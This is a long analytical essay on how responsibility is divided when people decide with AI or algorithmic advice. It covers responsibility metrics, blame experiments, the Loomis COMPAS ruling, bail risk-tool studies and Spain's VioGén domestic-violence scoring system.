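A second measure rates how reasonable the chosen action was. In the worked example, an alarm by itself implies a 72% chance of a real problem, but the person's own observation implies only 1%. Combining the two optimally gives 8%. The person dismisses the alarm, and the problem turns out to be real. The person's share of the information is 79%, so most of the basis for the decision was theirs. But dismissing the alarm had a much better expected result than acting on it, so the action gets the highest possible score for reasonableness.

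This separation of contribution from fault is useful, but the reasonableness score has a technical flaw because it depends on the units used to measure payoffs. The score is e raised to the expected value of the chosen action, divided by e raised to the expected value of the best action. In another of the paper's examples, an option only slightly worse than the best one scores 78%. Measuring the same payoffs in units a tenth of the size would reduce its score to about 9%, although the decision would be just as sensible.

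### How many things would have had to be different

*Responsibility and Blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, computer scientists who study causation, defines degrees of responsibility differently, by how close a factor came to being decisive in one particular case. A factor's degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on that factor. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each supporter was decisive and has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins by 11 to 0, five other votes would have to change first, so each supporter has a degree of 1/6.

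The scan in the clot case required both the AI's score and the physician's willingness to revise the estimate, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. These degrees are not shares, so they need not add up to 1. The physician who started at 60% would have ordered the scan without any score. Having the score rather than no score would have changed that physician's decision only if the starting estimate had been lower, say 40%. That is one change to the case, so the score's degree is 1/2.

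But the AI's score could also be compared with a lower one. This physician moved halfway towards the AI's score, so a score of 30% would have lowered the estimate to 45%, and the physician would have sent the patient home. If the model includes that possibility, the actual score was decisive and has a degree of 1. An investigator has to choose whether to ask what the physician would have done without the AI or with different advice from it.

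Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected to bear given what they knew. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and kill him. Only one rifle has live bullets, and none of them knows which. The marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. A doctor whose drug kills a patient may be fully responsible for the death but not to blame if the doctor didn't know about the side effect. Chockler and Halpern note that in law, what the doctor should have known may matter more than what the doctor did know.

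People's intuitions partly follow this formula. The review *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes an experiment in which teams counted triangles and participants then rated each player's responsibility for the result. The 1/(N + 1) formula predicted the ratings better than looking only at whether a player had been decisive, or at how far off the player's count was.

Douer and Meyer reject using the rule to design systems because it applies to a known set of actions and ignores probabilities. Later researchers have extended counterfactual methods to uncertain outcomes. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) divides responsibility using the Shapley value, which is the average of what each participant adds over every order in which the participants could join. In one example, an agent with an 80% chance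 of preventing the outcome gets more responsibility than one with a 40% chance. In the clot case, the Shapley value would assign a responsibility of 1/2, instead of 1, to each of the score and the physician's willingness to revise.

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, object that such methods tend to put too much blame on whoever contributed most. The physician who orders the scan contributes a great deal, but may have had good reason to trust a faulty score.

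The results also depend heavily on technical choices. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) applies several definitions of causation to simulated agents that make a series of decisions. Correcting for cases that violated basic requirements changed the agents' degrees of responsibility, and the largest total change ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on the method. A court given one such number by an expert witness would need to know how much it varied under other reasonable definitions.

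### Whether anyone is responsible

Dividing causal responsibility does not settle whether anyone is morally responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a responsibility gap. In the usual version of the argument, nobody controls or understands an opaque, autonomous machine well enough to be morally responsible for what it does. The machine cannot be responsible either, so when it causes harm there may be no one to hold responsible.

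Nyholm (2017) replies in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* that machines such as automated cars and military robots act in collaborations that humans initiate, supervise and manage, so there is usually somebody to hold responsible. The reply seems even stronger for AI advisors, which don't carry out the decision.

Ammeling, Aubreville and colleagues (2025), in *An interdisciplinary perspective on AI-supported decision making in medicine*, agree that the standard argument fits medical advice poorly, because the physician makes the final diagnosis, but they think part of the problem remains. They believe that a physician who disagrees with a diagnostic system cannot have a real exchange of reasons with it, as they could with a colleague, even if the system has explanation tools. The physician also has no control over errors that came from the training data. Chatbots that give arguments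 for their recommendations weaken the objection about dialogue, though even a fluent argument may not show how the system reached its answer.

The clot case involves a physician, a hospital and a provider, so there may be too many candidates for responsibility. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener calls this responsibility abundance. The effect on the patient can be similar to having too few candidates, because each one can blame the others.

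In *Owning Decisions* (2024), Jannik Zeiser instead argues that decisions express value judgments, and that AI advice can make it hard to identify a person whose judgments they are. A system that recommends "scan" instead of reporting a 70% chance of a clot has a threshold built in, which reflects somebody's view of how bad a missed clot is compared with an unnecessary scan. A physician who follows the recommendation acts on that view, perhaps without knowing what it is. If a clot is missed, it might be easy to find someone to compensate the patient, even though nobody at the hospital could explain why the risk was worth taking.

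In Douer and Meyer's second experiment, changing such a threshold raised students' measured share of responsibility from 43% to 85%, though the system's ability to distinguish the items stayed the same. The students could notice the mismatch because they got feedback after every trial. A physician who rarely learns the outcome could follow a system set to someone else's priorities for years without noticing.

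### Who gets the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that blame tends to fall on the nearest human, however little control that person had, and calls such people "moral crumple zones". The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here the human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. If Elish is right, investigators who start with the person at the controls will often overestimate that person's responsibility.

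*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that support part of this argument. The 1,801 participants imagined that a two-member team at a bank had made a harmful mistake with a loan, such as discriminating against applicants, but were not told which member was at fault. They rated the human 7 to 14 points more responsible on a 100-point scale when the teammate was an AI than when it was another human, even when they imagined themselves as the human. The researchers attribute this to people seeing the AI as less autonomous, and so regarding the human as the one who could have acted differently.

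*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) also reports that participants blamed a human more than an AI for the same action, but they blamed the human user less when they could also consider the developer. An inquiry that never mentions the developer may therefore increase the blame on the physician. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* reports that people blamed the driver most, even when the driver had no realistic chance to prevent the crash.

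Watching the person at work does not remove the bias. In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2022), 30 students did the rectangle task while 30 others sat behind them and saw every stimulus, verdict and decision. The observers gave too little weight to the system's abilities when judging the students' contribution. The students tended to attribute bad outcomes to the system more than to their own limits. Douer and Meyer point out that managers might therefore blame employees who were right to trust a system. The study again uses the ResQu model as its standard, so the caution about independent agreement applies to the size of any error, but it does not explain why observers and students were biased in different directions.

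The study of bail decisions found that people do not always excuse the machine. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, 746 people judged vignettes about drivers with an AI assistant. According to Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?*, participants held the assistant partly responsible even though they regarded it as a tool, but did not hold a navigation aid without AI responsible.

The human's formal role seems to explain some of the variation. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, participants held a supervisor more responsible when the AI was supervised than when it was fully autonomous. Similarly, in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*, 300 participants held a human reviewer less responsible as the AI's part in a legal decision grew. The scenarios also specified how much power the reviewer had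 to inspect and override the advice, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the AI's larger part from the effect of the reviewer's reduced power. In real decisions, the AI's part can grow while the human's power stays the same. A physician may keep full authority to override a system but contribute less, as Saad and Meyer's participants did when they supervised.

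## American judges and risk scores

Judges in American criminal courts can disregard a risk score, and they often have to give reasons for what they decide. Their cases are therefore a good test of how much a stated reason reveals about the influence of advice. In the best-known ruling on the subject, *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin reviewed a prison sentence that a trial judge had imposed after seeing scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes.

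### The Loomis case

Prosecutors believed Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied any role in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Under the plea agreement, the court dismissed the other three charges, but the judge could still consider them at sentencing.

The judge received a background report with COMPAS scores, which rated Loomis from one to ten on three risks: reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. He scored high on all three. The report warned that the scores were not intended to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender should go to prison. The prosecutor still asked the judge to use them in sentencing. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his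 record under earlier supervision and the risk assessment tools, which together suggested that he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". The two sentences totaled eleven years, six of them in confinement. The maximum was seventeen and a half years.

Loomis argued on three grounds that the use of COMPAS had violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure. First, he could not check whether his scores were accurate, because Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, treated the formula as a trade secret and would not disclose how it weighted the factors. Second, the scores described groups of similar offenders, so a sentence based on them was not specific to him. Third, the tool took his gender into account.

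All seven justices rejected the claim. On accuracy, they reasoned that Loomis had seen the same scores as the judge and could use other information to argue that they were wrong. He could also check the COMPAS report's 21 questions and answers, such as how many times police had arrested him (12). On group data, they agreed that a sentence determined by the score would raise a due process problem, but thought that a judge who weighed the score with other facts could still reach an individual sentence. On gender, they accepted that men reoffend more often than women, so a tool that ignored gender would misclassify both. They added that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his gender.

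The first of these answers is the weakest. Loomis could confirm that he had 12 arrests, but he could not find out how much they added to his score or whether a reasonable formula would have added that much. *Algorithmic Injustice*, a law review critique, argues that the court failed to protect due process rights. It is right, at least, that checking the inputs is a poor substitute for checking the formula.

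The court tried to make up for the secrecy with written warnings. Any background report that includes COMPAS scores must now caution the judge that:

- the company has kept secret how the tool weights factors and calculates scores;
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals;
- some studies have raised the question of whether the tool disproportionately classifies minority offenders as higher risk;
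- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need regular updating as populations change;
- the corrections department was the intended user, for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and sentencing was not the intended use.

The developer agrees with the last caution. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) reports him saying that he did not design the tool for sentencing. The warnings partly explain the system. They give a judge reasons to doubt a high score but no way to work out how much to discount it.

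The court also barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison somebody or for how long. Judges may use them to help assess whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community, as long as the score is not the deciding factor. In a case like Loomis's, these uses are hard to separate, because a judge who concludes that supervision would be unsafe has nearly decided on prison.

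### Reasons that would have been enough

The ruling also requires a judge who considers COMPAS to state other factors that "independently support the sentence imposed". This requirement is the most important part of the ruling for explaining hybrid decisions.

A judge can meet this duty even if the score changed the sentence. Suppose a judge reads a file and leans towards four years in prison, then sees a high score and settles on six. The law allows a wide range, so the seriousness of the crime and the offender's record may support six years as well as they support four. The judge can truthfully list both factors, and an appeal court would find the sentence well supported, even though the score added two years. A rule about independent support requires only that the reasons justify the sentence, whether or not they led the judge to choose it.

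At a hearing after sentencing, the trial judge said that Loomis's sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS and that the scores had only reinforced a view based on other factors. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin cited this statement as evidence and concluded that the judge had given the scores little or no weight. If the statement is correct, the scores made no difference to the sentence, just as the AI's 70% made no difference to the scan ordered by the physician who had started at 60%.

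But the statement is weak evidence. The judge made it while deciding whether to reopen the judge's own sentence, and nobody had recorded what sentence the judge had in mind before reading the scores. At the original hearing, the judge had named the tools among the grounds for ruling out probation. Both statements can be true, since a judge may mention a reason that the decision did not need, but the transcript can't show whether they are. Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS. That concession helps to show that the sentence was justifiable, but not that the judge would have chosen it without COMPAS.

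There is a good defence of the rule that judges must give reasons independent of the score. Appeal courts in Wisconsin review whether a sentencing judge reasoned from the facts on record and applied the law correctly, and a defendant who alleges that an improper factor played a part must prove it by clear and convincing evidence. No court can inspect a judge's mind, so no judge could prove that a score had no influence, and requiring such proof would amount to a ban on scores. Background reports also contain much other material, such as an offender's work history, whose influence nobody measures. The rule at least prevents a judge from sentencing on the score alone, and it gives the defendant reasons to contest that do not depend on a secret formula. If those reasons are proper and sufficient to support the sentence, a judge could fairly have imposed it without the tool.

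This is a convincing answer to whether the sentence should stand, but a much less convincing one to a defendant who asks why he got six years instead of four, because a judge could fairly have imposed either.

Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately to insist that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it, by which she meant depend on it. This distinction would be hard to enforce. A judge who gives a score some weight may choose a different sentence because of it, and the hearing transcript could look just like one in which the score changed nothing. Justice Abrahamson, also writing separately, would have required judges to discuss the tool's relevance, strengths and weaknesses on the record. That would show whether the judge understood the advice, but not how much it affected the sentence.

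Abrahamson also objected that the justices had refused to let Northpointe file a brief, even though they had asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers. The trial judge had to explain the decision to Loomis, but Northpointe, the only organisation that could have explained the system, had no duty to do so and did not get to address the court.

### What happens at the cutoff

Nobody can rerun Loomis's sentencing without the score, but researchers can estimate how much a recommendation matters across thousands of similar decisions without asking any judge. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) does this for bail, the decision about whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. It covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. Bail suits such a study better than sentencing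 because it has a narrower purpose. The law in that city required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again.

The city's tool adds up points for factors such as age and earlier convictions to produce a score from 0 to 30 for the risk of a new arrest, then sorts the scores into six levels. Judges see the level and a recommendation. The tool recommends detention at level 6 and release, with or without conditions, at every lower level.

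The inference runs as follows.

1. A defendant at the top of level 5 and one at the bottom of level 6 have nearly the same score, so on average they should be nearly equally risky.
2. The recommendation nevertheless changes from release to detention between them.
3. If judges ignored the tool, they would release both kinds of defendant at nearly the same rate.
4. In fact the release rate falls by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation changes.
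5. Since little else changes at that point, the recommendation probably causes most of the fall.

This evidence is stronger than the trial judge's statement in Loomis because it doesn't depend on anybody's memory or honesty. But the level on the page changes from 5 to 6 at the same point as the recommendation, so the fall may partly reflect judges' reaction to the top score. The comparison is also between two different recommendations. As with the physician's scan, what would have happened with no recommendation is a separate question. And the result applies to defendants near the cutoff, where judges may be more open to advice than in clearer cases.

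The fall is also an average. Suppose that judges would release 70 of 100 defendants near the cutoff if the tool recommended release, but only 56 if it recommended detention. Of the 44 defendants detained after the second recommendation, judges would have detained 30 anyway. The recommendation accounts for the other 14, assuming that no judge reacts by doing the opposite of what the tool recommends. An auditor could say that the advice caused about a third of these detentions. But all 44 files would contain a level 6, a recommendation to detain and a detention, so the auditor could not tell any of these defendants whether the advice caused their own detention.

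### Overrides

The judges in this city overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, yet their release rate fell sharply at the cutoff. A tool can strongly influence judges even if they often override it, because judges who reject most recommendations to detain may still detain many people whom they would otherwise have released.

Angelova and colleagues also tested whether the overrides improved decisions. For each judge, they compared the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again with the share that would have done so if the tool had chosen the same number of defendants to release. Holding the number fixed separates judges who predict badly from judges who are more lenient or more strict than the tool's designers. Nobody observes what detained defendants would have done if released, so Angelova and colleagues estimated it using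 the fact that the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random. Some judges released almost everyone below a given score, so their defendants' outcomes indicate how risky that whole group was.

In the study, 90% of the judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had tossed a coin. On average, overrides raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points. The other 10% did better than the tool. The two groups overrode it about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper, which suggests that the better judges made better use of information the tool lacked. In a survey, the better judges attached more importance to mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the weaker judges attached more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk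 defendants after hearing a case in which another released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

The conclusion depends on whether predicting misconduct is the right test. It's a reasonable test here because the law gave the judges no other aim, and counting only missed hearings or only new arrests gave similar results. It would be a poor test of a sentence like Loomis's, which also has to punish and deter.

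These results could help a court decide how much freedom to give its judges, but they would not help much with an individual complaint. Most estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to show who belongs to the skilled 10%. A defendant who stayed in jail because a judge overrode a recommendation to release could learn that such overrides are usually mistaken, but not whether the judge was wrong in their case.

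### Following advice and agreeing with it

Other studies report how often judges follow recommendations, which is easier to measure than influence. The rate varies widely between judges. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, a RAND study by Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024), found that 15% of judges followed release recommendations less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. Judges who often departed from the tool tended to count criminal history and the severity of the charge more heavily against defendants than the tool did. A judge's age, former occupation and district predicted some of the variation, but half of it was unrelated to anything the researchers knew about the judge.

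Judges who followed the recommendations at a high rate released more than three times as many defendants as those who followed them at a low rate, and the defendants assigned to the two groups reoffended at the same rate. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the stricter judges could release more people without harming public safety. For a defendant, which judge hears the case can therefore matter more than the score. The lenient judges may simply have agreed with the tool, so these results don't show that they released people because of it.

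Figures from New York City are ambiguous in the same way. The Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* covers 251,917 cases from 2021 to 2023. The city's tool recommended release on recognizance (release on a promise to return to court) in 88% of cases.

| Charge | Tool recommended release on recognizance | Judges followed that recommendation |
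|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 79% | 30% |
| Nonviolent felony | 77% | 51% |
| Misdemeanor | 92% | 83% |

Judges granted release on recognizance in 25% of all violent felony cases. Together with the figures in the table, this implies that they granted it in only about 6% of the violent felony cases for which the tool did not recommend it, although rounding makes that number uncertain. The difference between 30% and 6% overstates the effect of the recommendation, because defendants with a recommendation for release also had better records and judges would have released more of them in any case. The comparison at the cutoff in the mid-Atlantic city avoids this problem because it involves defendants with almost the same score.

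The New York figures show more about how judges depart from advice. In violent felony cases, the tool recommended release on recognizance for almost identical shares of Black, Hispanic and white defendants. Judges followed that recommendation for 43% of white defendants, 32% of Hispanic defendants and 26% of Black defendants. The Data Collaborative for Justice links the gap to judges giving extra weight to factors correlated with race, such as earlier convictions, that the tool had already counted. A judge who explained an override by citing the defendant's criminal record would be giving a relevant reason, but might not realise that the recommendation already took the record into account.

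### What judges say about scores

Judges tend to describe the scores as a minor part of their work. Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022), in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, asked eight sitting judges from two states to think aloud as they decided hypothetical bail cases. All eight worked in districts that used a tool called the Public Safety Assessment. Most said they concentrated on the charge and the defendant's record, and one said of the scores, "I never look at these, honestly".

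But some of the same judges described deferring to the tool. One accepted its recommendation when the risk was very low or very high and studied the details only for scores in the middle. Another followed it for consistency when it was close to the judge's own view. A third believed that judges had been told in training to go along with the recommendations so that researchers could evaluate the tool. One of the researchers, who had attended that training, recalled judges being told that they kept full discretion but that nobody could evaluate the tool if they never followed it. An organisation's written policy may therefore be a poor guide to how free its decision-makers think they are.

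The study mainly examined how judges use an explanation of the system. After each first decision, the researchers showed the judge a counterfactual explanation, which lists small changes to the defendant's details that would have changed the recommendation. For example, the tool might have recommended lighter conditions if the defendant had missed one earlier hearing instead of two. In theory, a judge who learns that a recommendation depends on one doubtful detail will trust it less.

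The judges at first took the changes for new facts about the defendant. Once they understood that the changes were hypothetical, they ignored them. The second group of four judges received more training, and nearly all of them could then explain the idea well, but they made no more use of it. Only one judge described when it might matter. That judge would question the tool if a single factor moved the recommendation by several steps.

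Yacoby and colleagues suggest that legal training is responsible. Lawyers often ask what would have happened if a person had acted differently, but the explanations described how a model would have treated a different person. The judges had an accurate account of what the recommendation depended on and saw no reason to mention it when explaining their decisions. Although eight judges are a small sample and another design might work better, the result is discouraging for anyone who expects an explanation of the system to improve the explanation of the decision.

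Judges may also underestimate the influence of scores. Yacoby and colleagues cite experiments by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in which lay people underestimated how much algorithmic advice affected them. Green and Chen also found that a risk score can change how much weight people give to risk, as well as how risky they think somebody is. This matters in sentencing, where a judge has to balance public safety against punishment, deterrence and rehabilitation. COMPAS addresses only the risk of reoffending and the need for treatment. If a score makes safety seem more important, a judge may give it more weight and choose a longer sentence, yet list the same factors as before and believe that the score changed nothing.

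For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large criminal courts and watched hearings in one of them. Many judges doubted the risk scores but used them when short of time. One described opening a file in court and going by the score because there was no time to read the rest. Judges also set scores aside when they disagreed with them. One routinely dismissed high scores that came from an old criminal record, as in the case of a 62-year-old charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack cocaine.

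Judges' public statements did not always match these uses. Most of the hearings Esthappan watched began with a statement that a "statistically validated risk assessment" guided the day's decisions. One judge admitted to sometimes citing the score to justify a release that the victim opposed. When a score was inconvenient, judges would say "despite the [risk score]" and add a brief moral assessment of the case. Judges feared headlines about somebody they had released, but faced no political consequences for detaining a person with a low score. Esthappan concludes that they invoked scores when it was politically useful and otherwise ignored them.

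Judges in these courts could therefore use the tool to deflect blame from themselves, a counterpart to the moral crumple zone, even though the decision was still legally theirs. For anyone reconstructing a judge's reasoning, whether the transcript mentions the score is thus poor evidence of whether the score changed the decision.

### Showing people that the AI may be biased

An explanation might still change decisions if it warned people about a specific fault. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 lay people in the United States who decided whether to grant parole to fictional offenders. Each participant made some decisions alone, some with an AI's recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart of how biased the AI was against an ethnic group. The researchers invented the recommendations and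 the charts, and made half of the recommendations wrong for every type of offender.

The advice's influence can be estimated from how often participants agreed with it, even though the study did not record a first answer for the cases with advice. Under this design, a participant who ignored the recommendations would have agreed with about half of them by chance. Participants agreed with 58.9%, so the advice probably had a modest effect. When they also saw the chart, they agreed with 56.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The warning about bias therefore did not detectably change how much people relied on the AI. Overall accuracy was about 60% in all three conditions.

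Daish and colleagues nevertheless report that the charts made decisions fairer. They measured how much each participant's accuracy differed between Black and white offenders, ignoring the direction of the difference. The average gap was 26.6 percentage points when participants decided alone, 16.7 with recommendations, and 11.1 with both recommendations and charts. The gaps between male and female offenders shrank similarly.

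The unequal numbers of decisions seriously weaken this conclusion. Participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with charts, and chance produces larger gaps over fewer decisions. An unbiased person who is right 60% of the time would have an average gap of about 27 points over 8 decisions, 20 over 16 and 14 over 32. The gaps in the experiment are about that size or smaller. The researchers ran a simulation beforehand and judged that the unequal numbers would not matter significantly, but chance alone could account for the whole decline. Repeating the experiment with equal numbers of decisions would show whether it does.

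### Written reasons for bail

Bail hearings often last only a few minutes, and most end with a short spoken ruling. As a different remedy, Smith (2026) proposes in *Requiring Written Bail Determinations* that judges explain in writing any decision other than release on recognizance. They would have to apply the factors listed in the law to the facts of the case, either immediately or by a short deadline. The exemption for release on recognizance is meant to give judges in a hurry an incentive to choose it.

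Smith hopes that writing explanations will make judges engage with each case and give higher courts something to review. Harris County, Texas, shows why this might help. Officers there dealt with up to 45 people in one session, at one or two minutes each, and seldom departed from a fixed schedule of bail amounts. Judges reviewed the amounts a day later and changed fewer than 1% of them in misdemeanor cases.

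Some states already require written reasons, with mixed results. In Illinois, which has abolished cash bail, judges must explain in writing why they detain somebody and why milder conditions would not be enough. The median hearing grew from four minutes to sixteen, and judges began to give more specific explanations, though the state made many other changes at the same time. In Kentucky, written reasons are sometimes so short that they explain almost nothing. Kentucky also requires judges to give written reasons when they depart from the state's bail schedule but not when they follow it. The same arrangement exists for some government risk tools in Europe.

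Smith considers three main objections:

- **The burden on courts.** A federal appeals court rejected a similar requirement for Harris County because it would have meant 50,000 written opinions a year. Smith replies that a system which can't afford to explain why it jails people is prosecuting too many of them. That may be true, but it will not help a judge with 45 cases to hear this morning.
- **Delay.** Defendants might wait in jail while a judge writes. Smith suggests strict deadlines, with automatic release if the judge misses them.
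- **Boilerplate.** Judges might paste in the same few sentences every time. Smith would require facts specific to the case, prompt review by another judge and regular audits. There is cause for doubt, since judges complied only about 13.5% of the time with a comparable duty to record findings in securities lawsuits.

Even if judges complied fully, their written reasons would have the same gap as those required in Loomis. A judge could write that a defendant had missed two hearings and faced a serious charge, and both facts could justify detention whether or not a level 6 had changed the decision. The core of Smith's proposal doesn't require judges to state what a risk score contributed. It does improve on Kentucky's rule, because the duty to give reasons depends on what happens to the defendant. A judge who detains somebody on the tool's recommendation has to write as much as one who detains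 somebody against it.

To show what the score changed, the record would also have to include the judge's provisional decision from before seeing the score. This would add little to a written ruling, but it would require a larger change in how courts work. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges generally made up their minds before the hearing, using a report that showed the risk levels and the recommendation on the same page as the defendant's record.

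## VioGén in Spain and IPIC in Britain: who must give reasons

A judge who detains somebody usually has to give at least a short reason. Officials who process large numbers of cases often write less, especially when they agree with a computer's recommendation. In Spain, police use VioGén to score the risk that a man reported for domestic violence will attack the same woman again. In Britain, the Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, uses IPIC (Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases) to recommend which cases its staff should act on next. Officials can depart from either tool's advice, but when they follow it they record little about why.

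### From questionnaire to protection

Police in most of Spain have used VioGén since 2007. The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* and AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) describe the main steps:

1. An officer interviews the woman, consults witnesses, documents and police databases, and answers about 35 yes-or-no questions. One asks whether threats or violence have escalated in the past six months, and another whether the woman has told the man that she wants to leave him.
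2. A formula gives some answers, such as signs of jealousy or suicidal tendencies in the man, more weight than others. It produces one of five levels of risk: negligible, low, medium, high or extreme.
3. The officer keeps that level or, if the danger seems greater, raises it by hand.
4. The police provide protection to match. At the lowest levels this mostly means follow-up calls, and at the highest it means a 24-hour guard.
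5. The officer sends the form and the score to the prosecutors and judges who handle the case.

The risk level can matter a great deal because it sets how soon an officer must check on the victim. The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* describes a woman who reported her ex-partner in January 2025. Her medium rating required a check within 30 days. She died in a fire at her home about three weeks later, and police arrested the ex-partner. A high rating would have required a check within a week, though nobody can know whether that would have saved her.

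Officers also influence the score before they see it, because the formula depends on their answers. Lobna Hemid, whom VioGén rated as low risk in January 2022, was tired during questioning and wanted to go home. Neighbours had heard her screams, but they told The New York Times that police never interviewed them. The police accepted the score, and her husband killed her seven weeks later. An investigator who asked only whether the officers should have overridden the score would overlook the interview, where more questions might have led to a different score. Another woman, Luz, was too afraid and ashamed to tell the police everything and repeatedly received a low score. Her risk level rose to extreme only after she began working with a specialist lawyer.

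### Where the 95% figure comes from

Accounts of VioGén often report that officers leave the score unchanged in 95% of cases, but they attribute the figure to different sources. AlgorithmWatch and the BBC credit a 2014 study without naming its authors, while The New York Times credits officials. Sanz Gallardo (2026), in *AI that suggests solutions*, credits an audit by Eticas, an organisation that studies the social effects of technology. The 2014 study is the oldest of these sources, so the others may be repeating it. If they are, the figure describes what officers did before the ministry revised the questionnaire in 2019 and reformed the system in 2025.

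Even if the 95% figure were current, it would not show how much officers rely on the formula, because a rate of agreement doesn't show what they would have chosen alone, as with the American judges. Some agreement is likely anyway, since the officer and the formula use the same answers. And if officers can only raise a score, they have to keep one they think is too high, which also counts as agreement.

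Sanz Gallardo argues that the recommendation often becomes a "concealed decision" because the score anchors the officer's later thinking and comes with a ready-made set of police measures. Both mechanisms are plausible, but the main evidence for them is that officers agree with the score 95% of the time, which could also happen if they agreed after careful thought.

The share of scores that officers change limits how many of the formula's mistakes they can have corrected. Suppose the formula is wrong in 15% of cases and officers change 5% of the scores. Even if every change fixes a mistake, 10% of the women still end up with the wrong risk level.

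Researchers could estimate how much the score influences courts with the method that Angelova and colleagues used for bail, by comparing how often judges grant restraining orders to women just below and just above the line between two levels. They would need the underlying scores, but the ministry has seldom given academics access to its data. Juan José Medina, a criminologist at the University of Seville, told the BBC that there are no good answers yet about how police and others use the tool.

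### 55 of 98 killings

The New York Times examined reports that a Spanish judicial agency published in most years from 2010 to 2022. The reports gave the VioGén scores of 98 women whom a partner or former partner later killed. Of these, 55 (56%) had a negligible or low score. The government counts 247 women killed after an assessment since 2007, but the ministry declined to disclose their scores. Sanz Gallardo gives the result as 55 of 247, which lowers the share to 22% by treating the other 149 women as if none had scored low.

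The 56% covers only women who were killed, so it isn't VioGén's overall error rate. Of the 92,000 women with active cases in 2024, VioGén classified 83% as facing little risk. If the scores were no better than chance, about 83% of the 98 women killed, or 81, would also have had low scores. The actual number was 55, which implies that killings were nearly four times as common among women with higher scores. The comparison is rough, because the 83% comes from one year and the killings from more than a decade.

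Police protection also distorts the share of killed women who had low scores. If police guarded every woman with a medium or higher score so well that none of them died, that share would be 100% even if the tool were excellent.

The ministry also objects that some of the killings came more than a year after the first assessment, and that in others the killer was a different partner. It adds that homicide is so rare that it is difficult to predict. About 0.03% of the 814,000 women who have reported gender violence since 2007 were killed after an assessment, so a tool that rated every woman as safe from homicide would be right 99.97% of the time but identify none of the women who were later killed. Moving everyone with a low score to a higher level would give the police about 76,000 more women to protect, and in some places one officer already works with more than 100 victims.

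Accuracy is easier to judge for repeat assaults, which VioGén's designers wanted to predict. About 8% of women with a negligible score and 14% of those with a low score have reported further harm. According to AlgorithmWatch, a 2017 study by the ministry's own team found an "area under the curve" between 0.658 and 0.8. This is the probability that a woman whose abuser attacked again has a higher score than one whose abuser did not. Random scores would give 0.5, so VioGén is informative but often ranks women in the wrong order.

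Some victims' organisations argue that no woman who reports an abuser should get a low score, because reporting is dangerous in itself: the man sees it as a challenge. On this view, the 55 scores were wrong however well the formula ranked the women.

### Who answered for the deaths

Stefany González Escarraman went to the police near Seville in 2016 after her husband had punched and choked her. Officers interviewed her for about five hours, and VioGén rated her risk as negligible. The next day a judge refused her a restraining order, citing the score and her husband's lack of a criminal history. Her husband killed her about a month later. The New York Times reports that her family won a verdict against the state in 2020 for failing to measure the risk adequately and protect her sufficiently.

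Article 106 of the Spanish constitution entitles people to compensation for harm that results from the operation of public services. Because the state both employed the officers and ran the tool, a court can find against it without deciding how much of the mistake came from the officers and how much from the formula. That division might have mattered more if a commercial provider, such as the company behind COMPAS, had been involved. It still matters to the police, who need to know whether to change the formula, the interview or the way officers review scores.

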